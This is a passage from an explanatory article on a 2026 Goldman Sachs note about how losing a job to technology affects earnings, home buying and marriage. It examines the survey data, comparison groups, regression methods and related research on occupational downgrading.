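# Goldman Sachs's April 2026 study of how losing a job to technology affects home buying and marriage

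## What Goldman Sachs found and the terms it uses

On 6 April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a research note on Americans who had lost jobs to new technology since about 1980. They found that these workers' earnings grew more slowly over the next ten years than those of people who never lost a job. People who lost a job this way early in their careers also bought homes later and were less likely to be married at any given age.

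Mei and Rindels wrote with artificial intelligence in mind, but they studied job losses from earlier technological changes, such as the spread of computers in the 1980s, as the nearest available precedent. Headlines about "losing your job to AI" tend to leave this out. The economists make a conditional claim, that AI-driven displacement "could impose lasting costs on affected workers".

Bank economists write research notes mainly for the banks' clients, and the public learned of this one through the news. Wallace's story for CNN, *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, mentioned delayed homeownership and the lower probability of marriage in its first sentence. Lichtenberg (2026) opened his Fortune article, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, with the finding that young graduates had coped better than older workers. He gave homes and marriage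 only one short paragraph, but it is the fullest public statement of those results. Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'* for Business Insider, mentioned delayed homeownership briefly and did not mention marriage. The uneven coverage probably reflects the note itself. Sor quotes its statement that the effects "also spill over into broader economic outcomes", which suggests that its main subject was pay and employment.

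### The terms

A *displaced worker* is someone who loses a job because the employer cut it, for example by closing an office. People who quit or are fired for cause do not count.

Mei and Rindels identified the occupations in which technology had driven the steepest falls in employment in each decade. These are the *technology-disrupted occupations*, and a *technology-displaced worker* is a worker displaced from one of them. The label depends on the occupation and does not require evidence that a machine took over the person's tasks, so it could also apply to a clerk whose firm went bankrupt for unrelated reasons. The note compares these workers with *other displaced workers*, who lost jobs in more stable occupations, and *never-displaced workers*, who have no such loss on record.

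*Scarring* is harm to a person's earnings or life that lasts for years after a job loss. Three months' pay lost while out of work is an ordinary cost of unemployment, but if the person still earns less five years later than they would have without the layoff, that is a scar. In *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World*, an article for Futurism, Wilkins objects that the metaphor makes the damage sound like a natural process, when rules on severance pay or help with finding work could change how much damage there is. The point is fair, though economists use the word only to mean that the harm persists, whatever its cause.

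*Real earnings* are earnings adjusted for inflation. If a worker's pay and prices both rise by 3% in a year, the worker's real earnings have not changed.

*Household formation* means setting up a home of one's own, alone or with a partner. It overlaps with buying a house and getting married, but a 27-year-old who moves out of a parent's house into a rented apartment has also formed a household. Wallace lists delayed household formation among the note's results, next to delayed homeownership. It is hard to tell from her story whether Mei and Rindels measured this separately, for instance by looking at when people left their parents' homes, or whether the phrase is another name for the marriage result.

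A *percentage point*, a term that caused confusion in the coverage, is the difference between two percentages. The note's main earnings result, as Lichtenberg quotes it, is that technology-displaced workers' real earnings "grow nearly 10 percentage points less than for never-displaced workers" over the ten years after the job loss. That gap is the total for the decade, or roughly one point a year.

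As an invented example, suppose two people each earn $50,000, and one loses a job to technology. Over ten years, the other's real earnings grow by 30%, to $65,000. The displaced worker's earnings grow by 10 percentage points less, which is 20%, to $60,000. Wilkins described growth as "nearly 10 percent slower", which implies a much smaller gap, because 10% off a growth rate of 30% leaves 27%, or $63,500. Wallace overstated the gap. She wrote that after ten years the displaced workers' earnings were 10 percentage points *below* the others', which most readers will take to mean 10% lower, or $58,500 here. The note's quoted sentence, which is about growth, is the version to rely on.

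### Homes and marriage

The housing result concerns people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35. According to Lichtenberg, they "accumulate less wealth over time, largely because they delay buying homes". Wealth here means what they own minus what they owe. The exact share of the shortfall due to delayed home buying is not public.

"Delay" also means only that these workers bought later. It doesn't indicate how many never bought or whether they ended up in cheaper houses. The sentence also leaves out whose wealth theirs is compared with. The article goes on to describe the same people as "also" less likely to be married than never-displaced peers, so the natural reading is that never-displaced workers are the comparison group for both results. For housing, though, this is an inference from a journalist's paragraph and could be wrong.

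For marriage, the article does name the comparison group. Workers displaced at 25 to 35 were less likely to be married "at any given age compared with never-displaced peers". At age 38, for example, a smaller share of the displaced group would be married. This could be because displaced workers marry later, never marry, or marry on schedule and then divorce. The measure doesn't separate these possibilities, so the finding doesn't show that job loss stops people from marrying or that it breaks up marriages.

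The size of the earnings gap also depends on the comparison group. Mei and Rindels found that earnings growth for workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking was nearly 10 points lower than for never-displaced workers and 5 points lower than for other displaced workers. Workers who lost jobs in stable occupations therefore also appear to have fallen behind never-displaced workers, by about 5 points. Roughly half of the larger gap is associated with losing a job at all, and the other half with losing it in a shrinking occupation.

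For marriage, the press reported only how workers displaced by technology compared with people who never lost a job, so we can't separate the effect of technology from the effect of job loss itself. Technology-displaced workers may have married less than other displaced workers did, or any layoff at 30 might have had the same effect.

### What is public and what is not

Goldman does not appear to have posted the Mei–Rindels note publicly, so any account of it has to rest on press reports and the passages they quote. The bank does release some of its research on jobs and AI. It published a summary of another economist's work later in April, and *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) links to a Goldman report from August that is online as a PDF.

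The quotations look reliable, since Sor and Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) give identical wording for a passage about displaced workers moving into more routine jobs. Paraphrases are less reliable, as the problem with the percentage points shows. Unfortunately, the housing and marriage results are public only in paraphrase. Lichtenberg's account is the fullest. According to a footer on his article, Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and an editor checked the result for accuracy. There is no particular reason to think he got the findings wrong, and CNN's account agrees with his as far as it goes, but relying heavily on his exact wording would be unwise.

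The reports also give no sizes for either result. They do not specify whether the delay in buying a home was months or years, or how far apart the marriage rates were. They give no margin of error, which is the range within which the true figure probably lies, given that a survey reaches only some of the population. This matters because a small group can produce a difference by chance. The study followed more than 20,000 people, but most of them will not have lost a job to technology between the ages of 25 and 35, and the reports do not give the number who did. The reports do not break down the results by sex, so a reader cannot tell whether the marriage result holds for both men and women or comes mostly from one of them.

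Mei published a second note on the subject at the end of October 2026, about people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports the note's results on how long these people took to find work and what kind of work they found. At most a year or two had passed since the layoffs, so there was probably little to report yet about home buying or marriage.

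### The other Goldman note

On the day the Mei–Rindels findings came out, the press also reported a separate note by another Goldman economist, Elsie Peng, which is easy to confuse with them. Peng estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 US jobs a month over the past year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, breaks this into about 25,000 jobs a month lost where AI replaces workers and about 9,000 gained where it makes workers more productive and employers want more of them. Goldman Sachs' own summary, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), adds that the net loss raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

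Peng inferred the effect on employment rather than counting layoffs. She scored occupations by how easily AI could replace the people in them and by how far it could assist them, then used regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to others. She cautioned that the true loss was probably smaller, because the estimate does not fully capture hiring to build data centers or the extra demand for labor that higher productivity brings. By the end of May, Goldman had lowered its estimate of net job losses to about 11,000 a month. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the improvement almost entirely to data-center construction. Goldman's most recent tally counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

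Peng estimated how many jobs AI is removing now. Mei and Rindels studied what happened to individual people over many years after older technologies had removed their jobs. Multiplying the two results would not give the number of postponed mortgages or marriages, even if the missing effect sizes were known, because Peng's 16,000 is a reduction in payroll growth, which can include hiring that never took place. A graduate whom no firm hires may be badly off but is not a displaced worker, and the Mei–Rindels results don't cover people in that position.

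Peng found that AI's job losses fall most heavily on young and inexperienced workers, while Mei and Rindels found that, among people who had already lost a job to technology, the younger ones recovered more of their earnings. Both findings can be true, but the two notes can seem to contradict each other. Fortune ran stories on them within three hours of each other that afternoon, reporting in one headline that Gen Z was taking the brunt of AI's job losses and in the other that Gen Z was not the most at risk.

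Much of the April coverage also cited a Goldman forecast that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers, or about 11 million people. That forecast came from the bank's earlier work, not from either note. In June, Goldman raised the estimate to more than 9% of jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026).

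## How the study compared displaced workers with others

### The surveys

Mei and Rindels took their data from the National Longitudinal Surveys, a US government program that interviews the same people repeatedly over decades. This lets researchers compare a person's pay ten years after a layoff with what they earned before it. Lichtenberg describes a sample of more than 20,000 people in two cohorts, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. The press accounts don't name the cohorts, but the birth years fit the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 and its 1997 successor.

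The older survey began with 12,686 people born from 1957 through 1964, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLSY79 Data Overview*. Interviewers questioned them every year from 1979 to 1994 and have done so every two years since. The younger survey began in 1997 with 8,984 people born from 1980 through 1984. Interviewers questioned them every year until 2011 and every two years after that, according to the bureau's *NLSY97 Data Overview*.

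Together the two surveys enrolled 21,670 people, which is presumably where "more than 20,000" comes from. The usable number is smaller because by 1990 the survey had dropped 2,722 members of the older cohort: most of a special military sample and all of a sample of poor people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The oldest people in the poor sample were 33 at their last interview, so none of them could be followed for ten years after losing a job at 25 or later.

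Because the housing and marriage results cover people who lost jobs between the ages of 25 and 35, the birth years also determine which layoffs the results can include. The older cohort was in this age range from about 1982 to 2000 and the younger one from about 2005 to 2020, so neither includes someone laid off at 30 in the dot-com bust of 2001. The latest interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, so only job losses up to about 2014 have a full ten years of follow-up. Much of the long-run evidence on early-career job loss therefore probably comes from people who lost their jobs in the 1980s and 1990s.

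At each interview, people in the older survey list every employer they have worked for since the previous interview. Interviewers then collect details about each job, including start and stop dates, hours, pay and occupation, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Jobs & Employers*. Coders give each occupation a standard Census code, except for very short or very part-time side jobs. Interviewers also ask why each job ended, so researchers can tell a layoff or a plant closing from a quit. The younger cohort has a week-by-week work record starting in 1994, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health for those Born 1980-1984*.

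A "job" in these data means an employer. If a firm bought word processors and moved a typist to the mail room on lower pay, the survey would not count this as a job loss. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Work History Job- and Gap-specific Survey Items* lists questions about weeks within a job when the person did no work for the employer. A factory worker whom the plant lays off and calls back after six weeks can therefore appear as someone with a gap in a job, and a researcher has to choose whether to count that as displacement.

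For the older cohort, the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Marital Status, Marital Transitions and Attitudes* lists marital status at every interview and the month and year each marriage began and ended. The younger cohort has a monthly record from age 14 that also covers cohabitation, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Marital & Marriage-Like Relationships*. Mei and Rindels could therefore have separated late marriage from divorce, though they did not do so in the published result.

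Data on homes and wealth are patchier. Interviewers asked the older cohort about home ownership from the start, and from 1985 they also asked about the home's value, the mortgage, savings and other debts. According to the National Longitudinal Surveys program's guide, they have asked these questions only every four years since 2000. But they asked them at nearly every interview while this cohort was in its late twenties and early thirties, the ages that matter here.

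The younger cohort answered the full wealth questions only at around ages 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Assets & Debts*. For someone who lost a job at 31, the survey would have measured wealth about a year before the loss and then not until about four years after it. Interviewers asked about housing more often. From 2007 they asked many owners when they had bought and what they had paid, and from 2010 they asked everyone about housing in every round. Researchers can therefore date a first home purchase much more precisely than the growth in wealth around it.

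### Which occupations count as disrupted

Mei and Rindels used the worker's occupation to decide whether technology caused a job loss, and they reclassified occupations for each decade since 1980. A summary for HR executives, *when tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years*, calls the disrupted occupations "shrinking, routine-heavy roles" and contrasts them with "steadier or growing fields".

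The list is not public, and neither is the rule for deciding whether technology caused a particular fall, rather than imports or a change in what customers wanted. Economists often score occupations by how routine their tasks are, reasoning that routine work is the easiest to automate. The study may have used a similar method, since coverage of it emphasizes routine jobs, but that is a guess.

A later Goldman report, published on 22 October 2026, gives some idea of what such a list looks like. It includes a sample of 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard. Zhao (赵) names all of them in a Chinese-language article, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*. They include typists, telephone operators, file clerks, proofreaders and bank tellers, but also dockworkers, cashiers and film projectionists. Each occupation's decline has a plausible technological cause, such as smart meters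 for meter readers or online booking for travel agents. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by about 25% on average in the five years after the technology arrived, and by nearly 60% for photo processors. Nothing indicates that Mei and Rindels used this list in April. Theirs changed from decade to decade and may have been longer.

### The two comparison groups

The note compares workers displaced by technology with workers who were never displaced to estimate the full effect of losing a job this way. It also compares them with other displaced workers to estimate what technology adds to the effect of an ordinary layoff.

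Estimates of lost earnings can vary greatly depending on which workers a study compares. Quinby and Wettstein (2025), in *Is the Scarring from Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?*, compared men who lost steady jobs in three recessions with men of the same race who stayed with one employer throughout. Ten years later, the displaced men were earning roughly 30% to 40% less, a far larger gap than Goldman found. But the study included only men who had been with the same employer for five years, who have more to lose. It also used Social Security earnings records, which don't give the reason a job ended, so it counted men as displaced only if their earnings dropped sharply when they left (by more than 51% in the recession of 1990–91). Selecting men with large initial losses makes large later losses more likely. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, but they shouldn't be used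 interchangeably.

The "never-displaced" group includes only people with no displacement on record in any of the years the researchers looked at. If Mei and Rindels applied this rule to the whole survey, a worker who kept a job through their thirties and lost one at 45 would be excluded even for the earlier years. The group would then consist of people with unusually smooth careers, chosen with hindsight. Technology-displaced workers can lose a second or third job and stay in their group. Part of the 10-point gap might come from this difference in selection.

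The reports describe the comparison group only as never-displaced workers or "peers", without giving their occupations. Quinby and Wettstein compared displaced Black men with Black men who had kept their jobs, because pay growth already differed by race. The equivalent here would be to compare typists who lost their jobs with typists who didn't. If Goldman's never-displaced group also includes nurses and electricians, the 10 points include any slow pay growth typists would have had even without a layoff.

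### The standard regression

Economists who study job loss usually estimate an equation of the following kind. It is the one Quinby and Wettstein used, slightly simplified and with technology in the place of race:

y(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + Σ b(k)·D(i,t,k) + Σ c(k)·T(i)·D(i,t,k) + e(i,t)

The sums run over k, the number of years since the job loss.

- y(i,t) is the outcome for person i in year t, usually the logarithm of real earnings.
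- a(i) is the person effect, a constant for each individual. It takes out everything about a person that stays the same, such as where they grew up, so that the comparison is between changes in people's earnings.
- g(t) is the year effect, a constant for each calendar year. It takes out whatever affected everyone at once, such as the recession of 2009.
- D(i,t,k) is an indicator. It equals 1 if person i lost a job k years before year t, and 0 otherwise. For never-displaced workers it is always 0. The number b(k) is therefore how far other displaced workers have fallen behind never-displaced workers after k years, measured against the gap in a base year before the loss.
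- T(i) equals 1 if person i lost the job in a technology-disrupted occupation. Economists call T(i)·D(i,t,k) an interaction, because it switches on only when both parts equal 1. The number c(k) is the extra amount by which technology-displaced workers have fallen behind.
- e(i,t) is what remains, including luck, illness and mistakes in the data.

Quinby and Wettstein also included age and age squared, because pay tends to rise quickly in people's twenties and then level off. They followed people from five years before each recession to ten years after it.

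In these terms, Goldman's year-ten earnings result is that b(10) and c(10) are each about −5 percentage points, which together make the gap of nearly 10 points from never-displaced workers. The press accounts do not show whether Mei and Rindels estimated an equation like this. They may have used a simpler method, such as comparing average growth in the three groups after adjusting for age and schooling.

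It matters because the full version allows a check. The values of b and c for the years before the job loss should be close to zero. If they are already falling three years before the layoff, something else was going wrong for these workers, and the layoff cannot explain all of the decline. None of the press accounts mentions such a check.

A smaller complication is that zero has no logarithm, so a calculation using the logarithm of annual earnings leaves out anyone who was out of work for the full year. Quinby and Wettstein therefore treated employment as a second outcome. If Mei and Rindels used logarithms and did not measure employment separately, their earnings result omits the people who fared worst, and the true loss is larger than 10 points.

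### Reading the earnings result

An example with three imaginary workers can illustrate the result for both comparison groups. All three start out earning $50,000, and their earnings growth rates are invented to fit the gaps that Goldman found.

| Worker | Real growth over ten years | Real pay in year ten | Compared with never-displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-displaced | 25% | $62,500 | |
| Other displaced | 20% | $60,000 | 4% less |
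| Technology-displaced | 15% | $57,500 | 8% less |

The technology-displaced worker ends up earning 8% less than the never-displaced one but $7,500 more than at the start, after inflation. The reports don't give the growth in everyone's pay, so it is unclear whether actual workers in this position also earned more than at the start. If never-displaced workers' pay had grown by only 5% after inflation, the same 10-point gap would mean that displaced workers' pay fell by 5%.

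Goldman measured slower growth in earnings, so the "yearslong pay cut" in the headline on Sor's story overstates the finding. To most people, a pay cut means earning less than before. Lichtenberg described the finding correctly in October when he wrote that earnings "grew more slowly".

Sor reports that workers displaced by technology took an average pay cut of 3% when they returned to work, whereas Lichtenberg's April article says their loss was more than 3% larger than that of other displaced workers. Both claims can be roughly right if the other displaced workers lost almost nothing, and Wallace describes the effect on them as negligible. The 3% is a short-run figure, not the ten-year result or a cut that recurs every year.

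The figures in the table would change if Mei and Rindels measured growth from the first pay in the new job, after the 3% drop. The technology-displaced worker would then start from $48,500 and reach $55,775, nearly 11% behind. The figures would also change if the 10-point gap were logarithmic. Economists who work in logarithms often describe a gap of 0.10 as "10 percentage points", although it means earnings about 9.5% lower. In that case the worker would reach about $56,550, and Wallace's version, in which earnings end up 10 points below, would be more accurate than it appears. The plain reading of the note's sentence is still safer.

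The total money lost over the decade depends on how quickly the year-ten gap opens. If the gap for the technology-displaced worker in the table widens by the same amount each year, the losses total around $25,000. If most of the gap opens at once and stays open, they total nearly twice that.

### What could be wrong with the comparison

The most serious worry is selection, meaning differences between the groups that existed before anyone lost a job, since employers don't lay people off at random. In Quinby and Wettstein's data, the men who later lost their jobs had already been earning less than men of the same race who kept theirs. Person effects correct for such differences only if they are fixed, so they don't help if the workers who lost their jobs were already advancing more slowly, for example because they had stopped learning new skills. Quinby and Wettstein tried to limit the problem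 by studying recessions, when firms also let good workers go, but they say they cannot rule it out.

Shrinking occupations have a selection problem of their own, because many people leave before the layoffs come. According to Zhao, Goldman's October report found that the rate at which people left their jobs rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. That rate includes people who quit. A bank teller who anticipated the cash machines and retrained in time does not count as a displaced worker. Those who stayed until the layoff may have been less mobile to begin with. If so, they would have recovered more slowly than the average teller whatever the cause of the layoff, and the study would overstate how much of the gap is due to technology.

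Labelling occupations after the fact creates another difficulty. Nobody could know in 1991 which occupations would shrink most during the 1990s, and an occupation gets the label partly because its laid-off workers failed to get back into it. If file clerks had quickly found other jobs as file clerks, employment in the occupation would have fallen less, and it might not have been labelled at all. The definition therefore includes some slow recovery. This is harmless for a historical question about people whose line of work went on to disappear, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the result to occupations that look vulnerable today, since some of those will turn out to do fine.

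Some participants also stopped responding. In 2022, interviewers reached 6,413 of the 9,964 people still eligible in the older cohort, or 64%, though some of the others had died. In the younger cohort, 6,569 people took part in 2023–24, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives as 73% of the original sample. Drop-out distorts the comparison little if it is equally common in all three groups. But people who lose a job and then move to look for work are harder to find, and if the hardest-hit drop out most often, the remaining data understate the effects of job loss.

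The Bureau supplies weights, which count some respondents more heavily to make up for people who are missing and for groups the survey deliberately oversampled. Weights can correct only for traits the survey staff know about, so they can't account for a divorce or an eviction after someone's last interview. Quinby and Wettstein also tried their analysis on another long-running survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, but left out the results because the samples were very small and so many people had dropped out that they doubted the method would work. The Social Security records they used had almost no drop-out, but those records don't include marriages or mortgages, so a study of home buying and marriage has to rely on surveys.

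The last weakness is that the data depend on people's memory. Since the interviews moved to every second year, people have had to recall up to two years of jobs at a time, and those who miss a round are asked about the whole period when they return. Some will forget a brief job that ended in a layoff, and others will say they were laid off when they were fired. A person who forgets their only job loss ends up in the never-displaced group, which makes the gap between the groups look smaller. But people probably remember disastrous layoffs best, which makes the recorded losses look worse than the typical one. It is hard to say which error is larger.

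### Why marriage is the hardest result to interpret

The public marriage result compares technology-displaced workers only with workers who were never displaced. In the regression's notation, it is the sum of b(k) and c(k), which cannot be separated. Lichtenberg's statement about never-displaced peers would still be true if the part due to technology were zero, or even if technology-displaced workers married more than other displaced workers.

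Person effects, which subtract each person's own past, are also much less useful for marriage than for pay. A worker's earnings at 28 are a reasonable guide to what they would have earned at 32 without a layoff, but being single at 28 is a poor guide to whether they would have married by then. Some single 28-year-olds will marry within two years and others never will, yet their survey records up to that point look the same. Subtracting the past therefore removes almost none of the difference between them, and the researcher has to compare different people with each other. Anything that affects both job security and marriage, such as poor health or a declining home town, can then produce a gap even if the layoff had no effect. The same is true of buying a first home.

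Lichtenberg's phrase "at any given age" suggests that Mei and Rindels sorted people by whether they lost a job between 25 and 35, then compared the share who were married at each age. If so, the chart would include 26-year-olds who did not lose their jobs until they were 33. A marriage gap at 26 could hardly come from a layoff seven years later, except perhaps for someone who saw it coming, so it would be a sign of selection. The press accounts leave out the most useful thing the chart could show, which is whether the gap already existed at the youngest ages or opened only after the job losses.

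Differences between the two cohorts could also skew the comparison. Americans born in the early 1980s married later than those born around 1960, so if the younger cohort makes up a larger share of the technology-displaced group than of the never-displaced group, the technology-displaced will look less married simply because of when they were born. Adjusting for birth year easily fixes this, and Goldman's economists very likely did so, but the coverage doesn't mention it. Women tend to marry younger than men and held most of the jobs as typists and telephone operators, so a technology-displaced group with many women would also look more married in its twenties unless the comparison adjusted for sex.

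A better test would start with people who were single when they lost their jobs. It would match those from technology-disrupted occupations with those from stable ones by age, sex and birth year, and count how many in each group had married after two, five and ten years. Both surveys record the month of each marriage, so the data exist, but there might be too few matched people to give a clear answer.

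## Why earnings stay lower for ten years

Most of the earnings gap opened after workers displaced by technology had found new jobs. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, which costs someone on $50,000 a year a little over $4,000. Their pay fell by only about 3% when they returned to work. Neither loss can explain a gap that is still there ten years later.

Other displaced workers had a negligible initial loss, by Wallace's account, so nearly all of their earnings shortfall built up later. They seem to have gone back to roughly their old pay and then missed out on raises. Workers displaced by technology took a small pay cut and then missed out on more raises than the other group did.

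An initial loss this small is unusual. Bana (2019), in *Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers*, studied Americans who lost full-time jobs between 2001 and 2013 because their workplace closed or moved. Those who had found new work were earning 25% less per week on average. But these workers were about 43 and had been with their employer for nearly seven years, on average, and many lost their jobs around the Great Recession. Goldman's surveys began with teenagers and people in their early twenties, so many of the job losses probably came early in a career, when people have less pay to lose and more raises ahead of them. In a 2003 study of young adults in the older of those surveys, Lori Kletzer and Robert Fairlie found that much of the long-run cost of displacement was the pay growth these workers missed.

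### How downgrading works

Mei and Rindels' main explanation is occupational downgrading: moving after a job loss into more routine work that uses fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. The glass blowers of the early 1900s are an older example. *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) describes how their craft lost much of its value when manufacturers adopted a machine for making sheet glass, which needed skilled operators but not blowers. By 1905 many of the hand plants had gone out of business, and the wages of blowers and the gatherers who worked with them had fallen by 40%.

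A blower who lost his job at one hand plant could not get his old wage at another, because the machine had lowered the value of his skill at all such plants. In an ordinary layoff, such as when a bakery closes because its landlord wants the building, the baker's skill is still worth as much to the bakery across town.

The glassblower could learn to run the machine, or he could downgrade by taking a job that required no knowledge of glass. If he downgraded, his pay fell because his new employer had no use for most of what he knew. It stayed low because his old skill never regained its value and the routine job probably taught him little that would earn him a raise.

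The disrupted occupations in Goldman's study were mostly routine, so a displaced worker's next job can require only slightly less skill. A typist who becomes a cashier no longer needs some of her judgment about spelling and layout. Her new occupation is also vulnerable, since cashiers are on Goldman's October list too.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, turn this account into a model and test it. Their *Online Appendix* (2022) sets out a simple version with two occupations. The high-technology occupation pays more but takes only workers whose skill is above a threshold, and everyone else works in the low-technology one. A better version of the technology then raises both the pay and the threshold in the high-technology occupation. Workers who lose high-technology jobs can return to that occupation only if they meet the new threshold, and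 the others have to take low-technology jobs.

Suppose the upgraded job pays a fraction γ more than the old one, the low-technology job pays a fraction η less, and a share π of the displaced workers fall below the new threshold. The average change in their pay is then

(1 − π)γ − πη

which is negative whenever π is greater than γ/(γ + η). If the upgraded job pays 5% more and the fallback pays 20% less, the average worker loses out once more than a fifth of the group cannot meet the new threshold. If 40% cannot, the average loss is 5%, although the other 60% are better off than before. The loss falls entirely on people who change occupation.

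The model also helps explain why losing the job matters so much. A worker who is below the new threshold but keeps the old job still uses the old technology at the old wage. Their skill is already worth less to other employers, but this affects their pay only when the job ends.

### Evidence that lost skills matter

Braxton and Taska used nearly all the job vacancies posted online in the United States to measure technological change in each occupation. Their measure was the growth between 2007 and 2017 in the share of advertisements asking for computer or software skills. They then examined the pay of displaced workers from each occupation, using the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey that asks people about jobs they lost in the previous three years. Workers from the occupations where software requirements had grown fastest lost the most pay. Braxton and Taska conclude that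 technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. The estimate was about 50% in an early version of the paper, in Braxton's thesis, *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics* (2020).

In a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, they add that the result came mostly from workers who switched out of the most exposed occupations, as the model predicts.

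The similarity between Braxton and Taska's 45% and the half of Goldman's 10-point gap associated with losing a job in a shrinking occupation is mostly a coincidence. The 45% is a share of the average loss among displaced workers from all occupations, while Goldman's figure compares shrinking occupations with stable ones. Software requirements grew fastest in a set of occupations different from Goldman's shrinking ones. That set, led by architecture, neither shrank nor expanded on average.

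An architect who lost her job because she never learned the new design software would therefore probably count as an "other displaced worker" in Goldman's study, even though technology had made her skills obsolete. If many workers are like her, the 5-point difference between Goldman's two displaced groups understates technology's effect.

Bana's study is closer to Goldman's comparison because she asked whether people fare worse when they lose a job in a shrinking occupation. No yearly count of jobs by state and detailed occupation exists, so she estimated one from the growth of each state's industries and the mix of occupations they employ. She included only people who lost jobs because their workplace closed or moved, since a firm that closes cannot choose to keep its best workers. When an occupation's growth rate was about 4 percentage points lower (one standard deviation, a measure of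 typical variation), people displaced from it were out of work 16.1% longer and earned 9.2% less per week once they found a job.

Bana also found that the state of a worker's industry mattered little once she accounted for occupation. A bookkeeper at a failing steel company can keep books for a hospital, but will struggle if nobody is hiring bookkeepers. This fits the downgrading account well. However, her results cover declines of every kind, and they were strongest for the occupation's growth in the year of the job loss, which she takes as a sign that temporary conditions were responsible. A slump that ends within two years should do less lasting damage than technology that permanently replaces workers.

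### Where people go next

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues looked directly at where people from shrinking occupations ended up between 2018 and 2024. They took occupations in which language models could affect a large share of the tasks, and used the government's ten-year employment projections to sort them into growing, stable and declining. They then used the Current Population Survey, the government's main household survey on employment, to see which occupations people moved between from one year to the next.

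Their headline result is that the odds of entering a declining occupation rather than a growing one are 5.2 times as high for people who leave a declining occupation as for people who leave a stable one. This estimate comes from a model that allows for the size of each occupation. It is easy to misread because the plain shares are much closer together. Of the people who left a declining occupation, about 38% entered another declining one, about a third entered a stable one and about 28% entered a growing one.

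Song and colleagues count a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5% higher than the old one's. Only 30% of moves from one declining occupation to another were upward. The other 70% were downward or sideways, but their introduction describes nearly all of these as moves to a lower status, which goes beyond what they measured. Overall, though, 41% of moves out of declining occupations were upward, compared with 34% out of stable occupations and 31% out of growing ones. Perhaps declining occupations pay less to begin with, so more of the alternatives pay better.

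"Trap" therefore seems too strong. The study supports the weaker claim that a substantial minority of people who leave a declining occupation move to another declining occupation and usually gain nothing by it. The study also includes everyone who changed occupation, not only those who had lost a job, and people who leave by choice probably do better than people with rent due and no income.

### Losing a job again

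Sor reports that Goldman found a higher risk of renewed unemployment for ten years after a technology-driven job loss, though the press accounts do not include the size of the increase. Working in a second declining occupation may also help explain this higher risk.

A worker who has moved down into routine work may find that newer technology can do that job too. New employees are also at risk because many firms lay off their most recent hires first. After each further job loss, the worker has to search again and take another starting wage, so part of the earnings gap in year ten may come from a second or third layoff.

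These later job losses are part of the first layoff's cost only if it moved someone from a secure job to an insecure one. They could also happen because some people were always more likely than most to lose jobs.

### What any layoff costs

Downgrading has competition as an explanation, because workers lose other things with a job besides the use of a skill.

One reason is lost seniority. Pay often rises with years at a firm, and not always because the worker has become more productive. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a review of the theories, describes firms that hold back part of a worker's pay in the early years and pay it later to encourage people to stay and work hard. A worker who loses the job halfway through has accepted the lower early pay but misses the higher pay that was meant to make up for it, and the next employer doesn't owe them the difference.

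Workers can also lose a good match with an employer. Two salespeople with the same training may perform very differently at the same company because one gets on better with its customers. People often find a good match only after trying several employers, and a layoff means they have to search again.

Much of the growth in people's pay comes from moving to better jobs. Someone who has to restart lower down can spend years getting back to where they were, while a colleague who kept the job moves up again. This explains slow earnings growth over a decade better than lost seniority does, because seniority pay disappears all at once.

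All of this can happen to anyone who is laid off. If Goldman's two displaced groups lose the same amount of seniority, good job matches and later raises, these losses cancel out when the groups are compared, and the remaining 5 points reflect whatever is specific to a shrinking occupation.

But the losses may not be the same. *Training, technological changes, and displacement*, a study of American workers in the 1990s, combined data on training in each industry and occupation with surveys of displaced workers. The older workers who lost jobs to technology had been earning more than other displaced workers, and their pay had risen faster with each year at the firm, so they had more to lose. On this account, much of their extra loss was the value of training that was useful only at their old employer, which they would have lost even if they had found another job in the same occupation.

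Mei and Rindels write that downgrading happens "likely because" technology eroded the value of workers' skills. The surveys record which occupation a person moved into, so the economists could observe the downgrading, but they inferred the reason for it. Braxton and Taska's results make this a good inference, though I would not attribute all 5 points to skill erosion.

Technology can also slow the careers of people who keep their jobs. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used more than 18 million American résumés to estimate workers' expected lifetime earnings by occupation and place, including the chance of moving into a better occupation. One extra industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered this figure by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the fall came from lower wages and a third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. If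 Goldman's never-displaced group includes people whose prospects shrank in this way, technology slowed that group's earnings growth too, and the 10-point gap leaves out that loss.

### Studies that follow the whole occupation

The studies that follow everyone in an affected occupation, including those who kept their jobs, find smaller losses.

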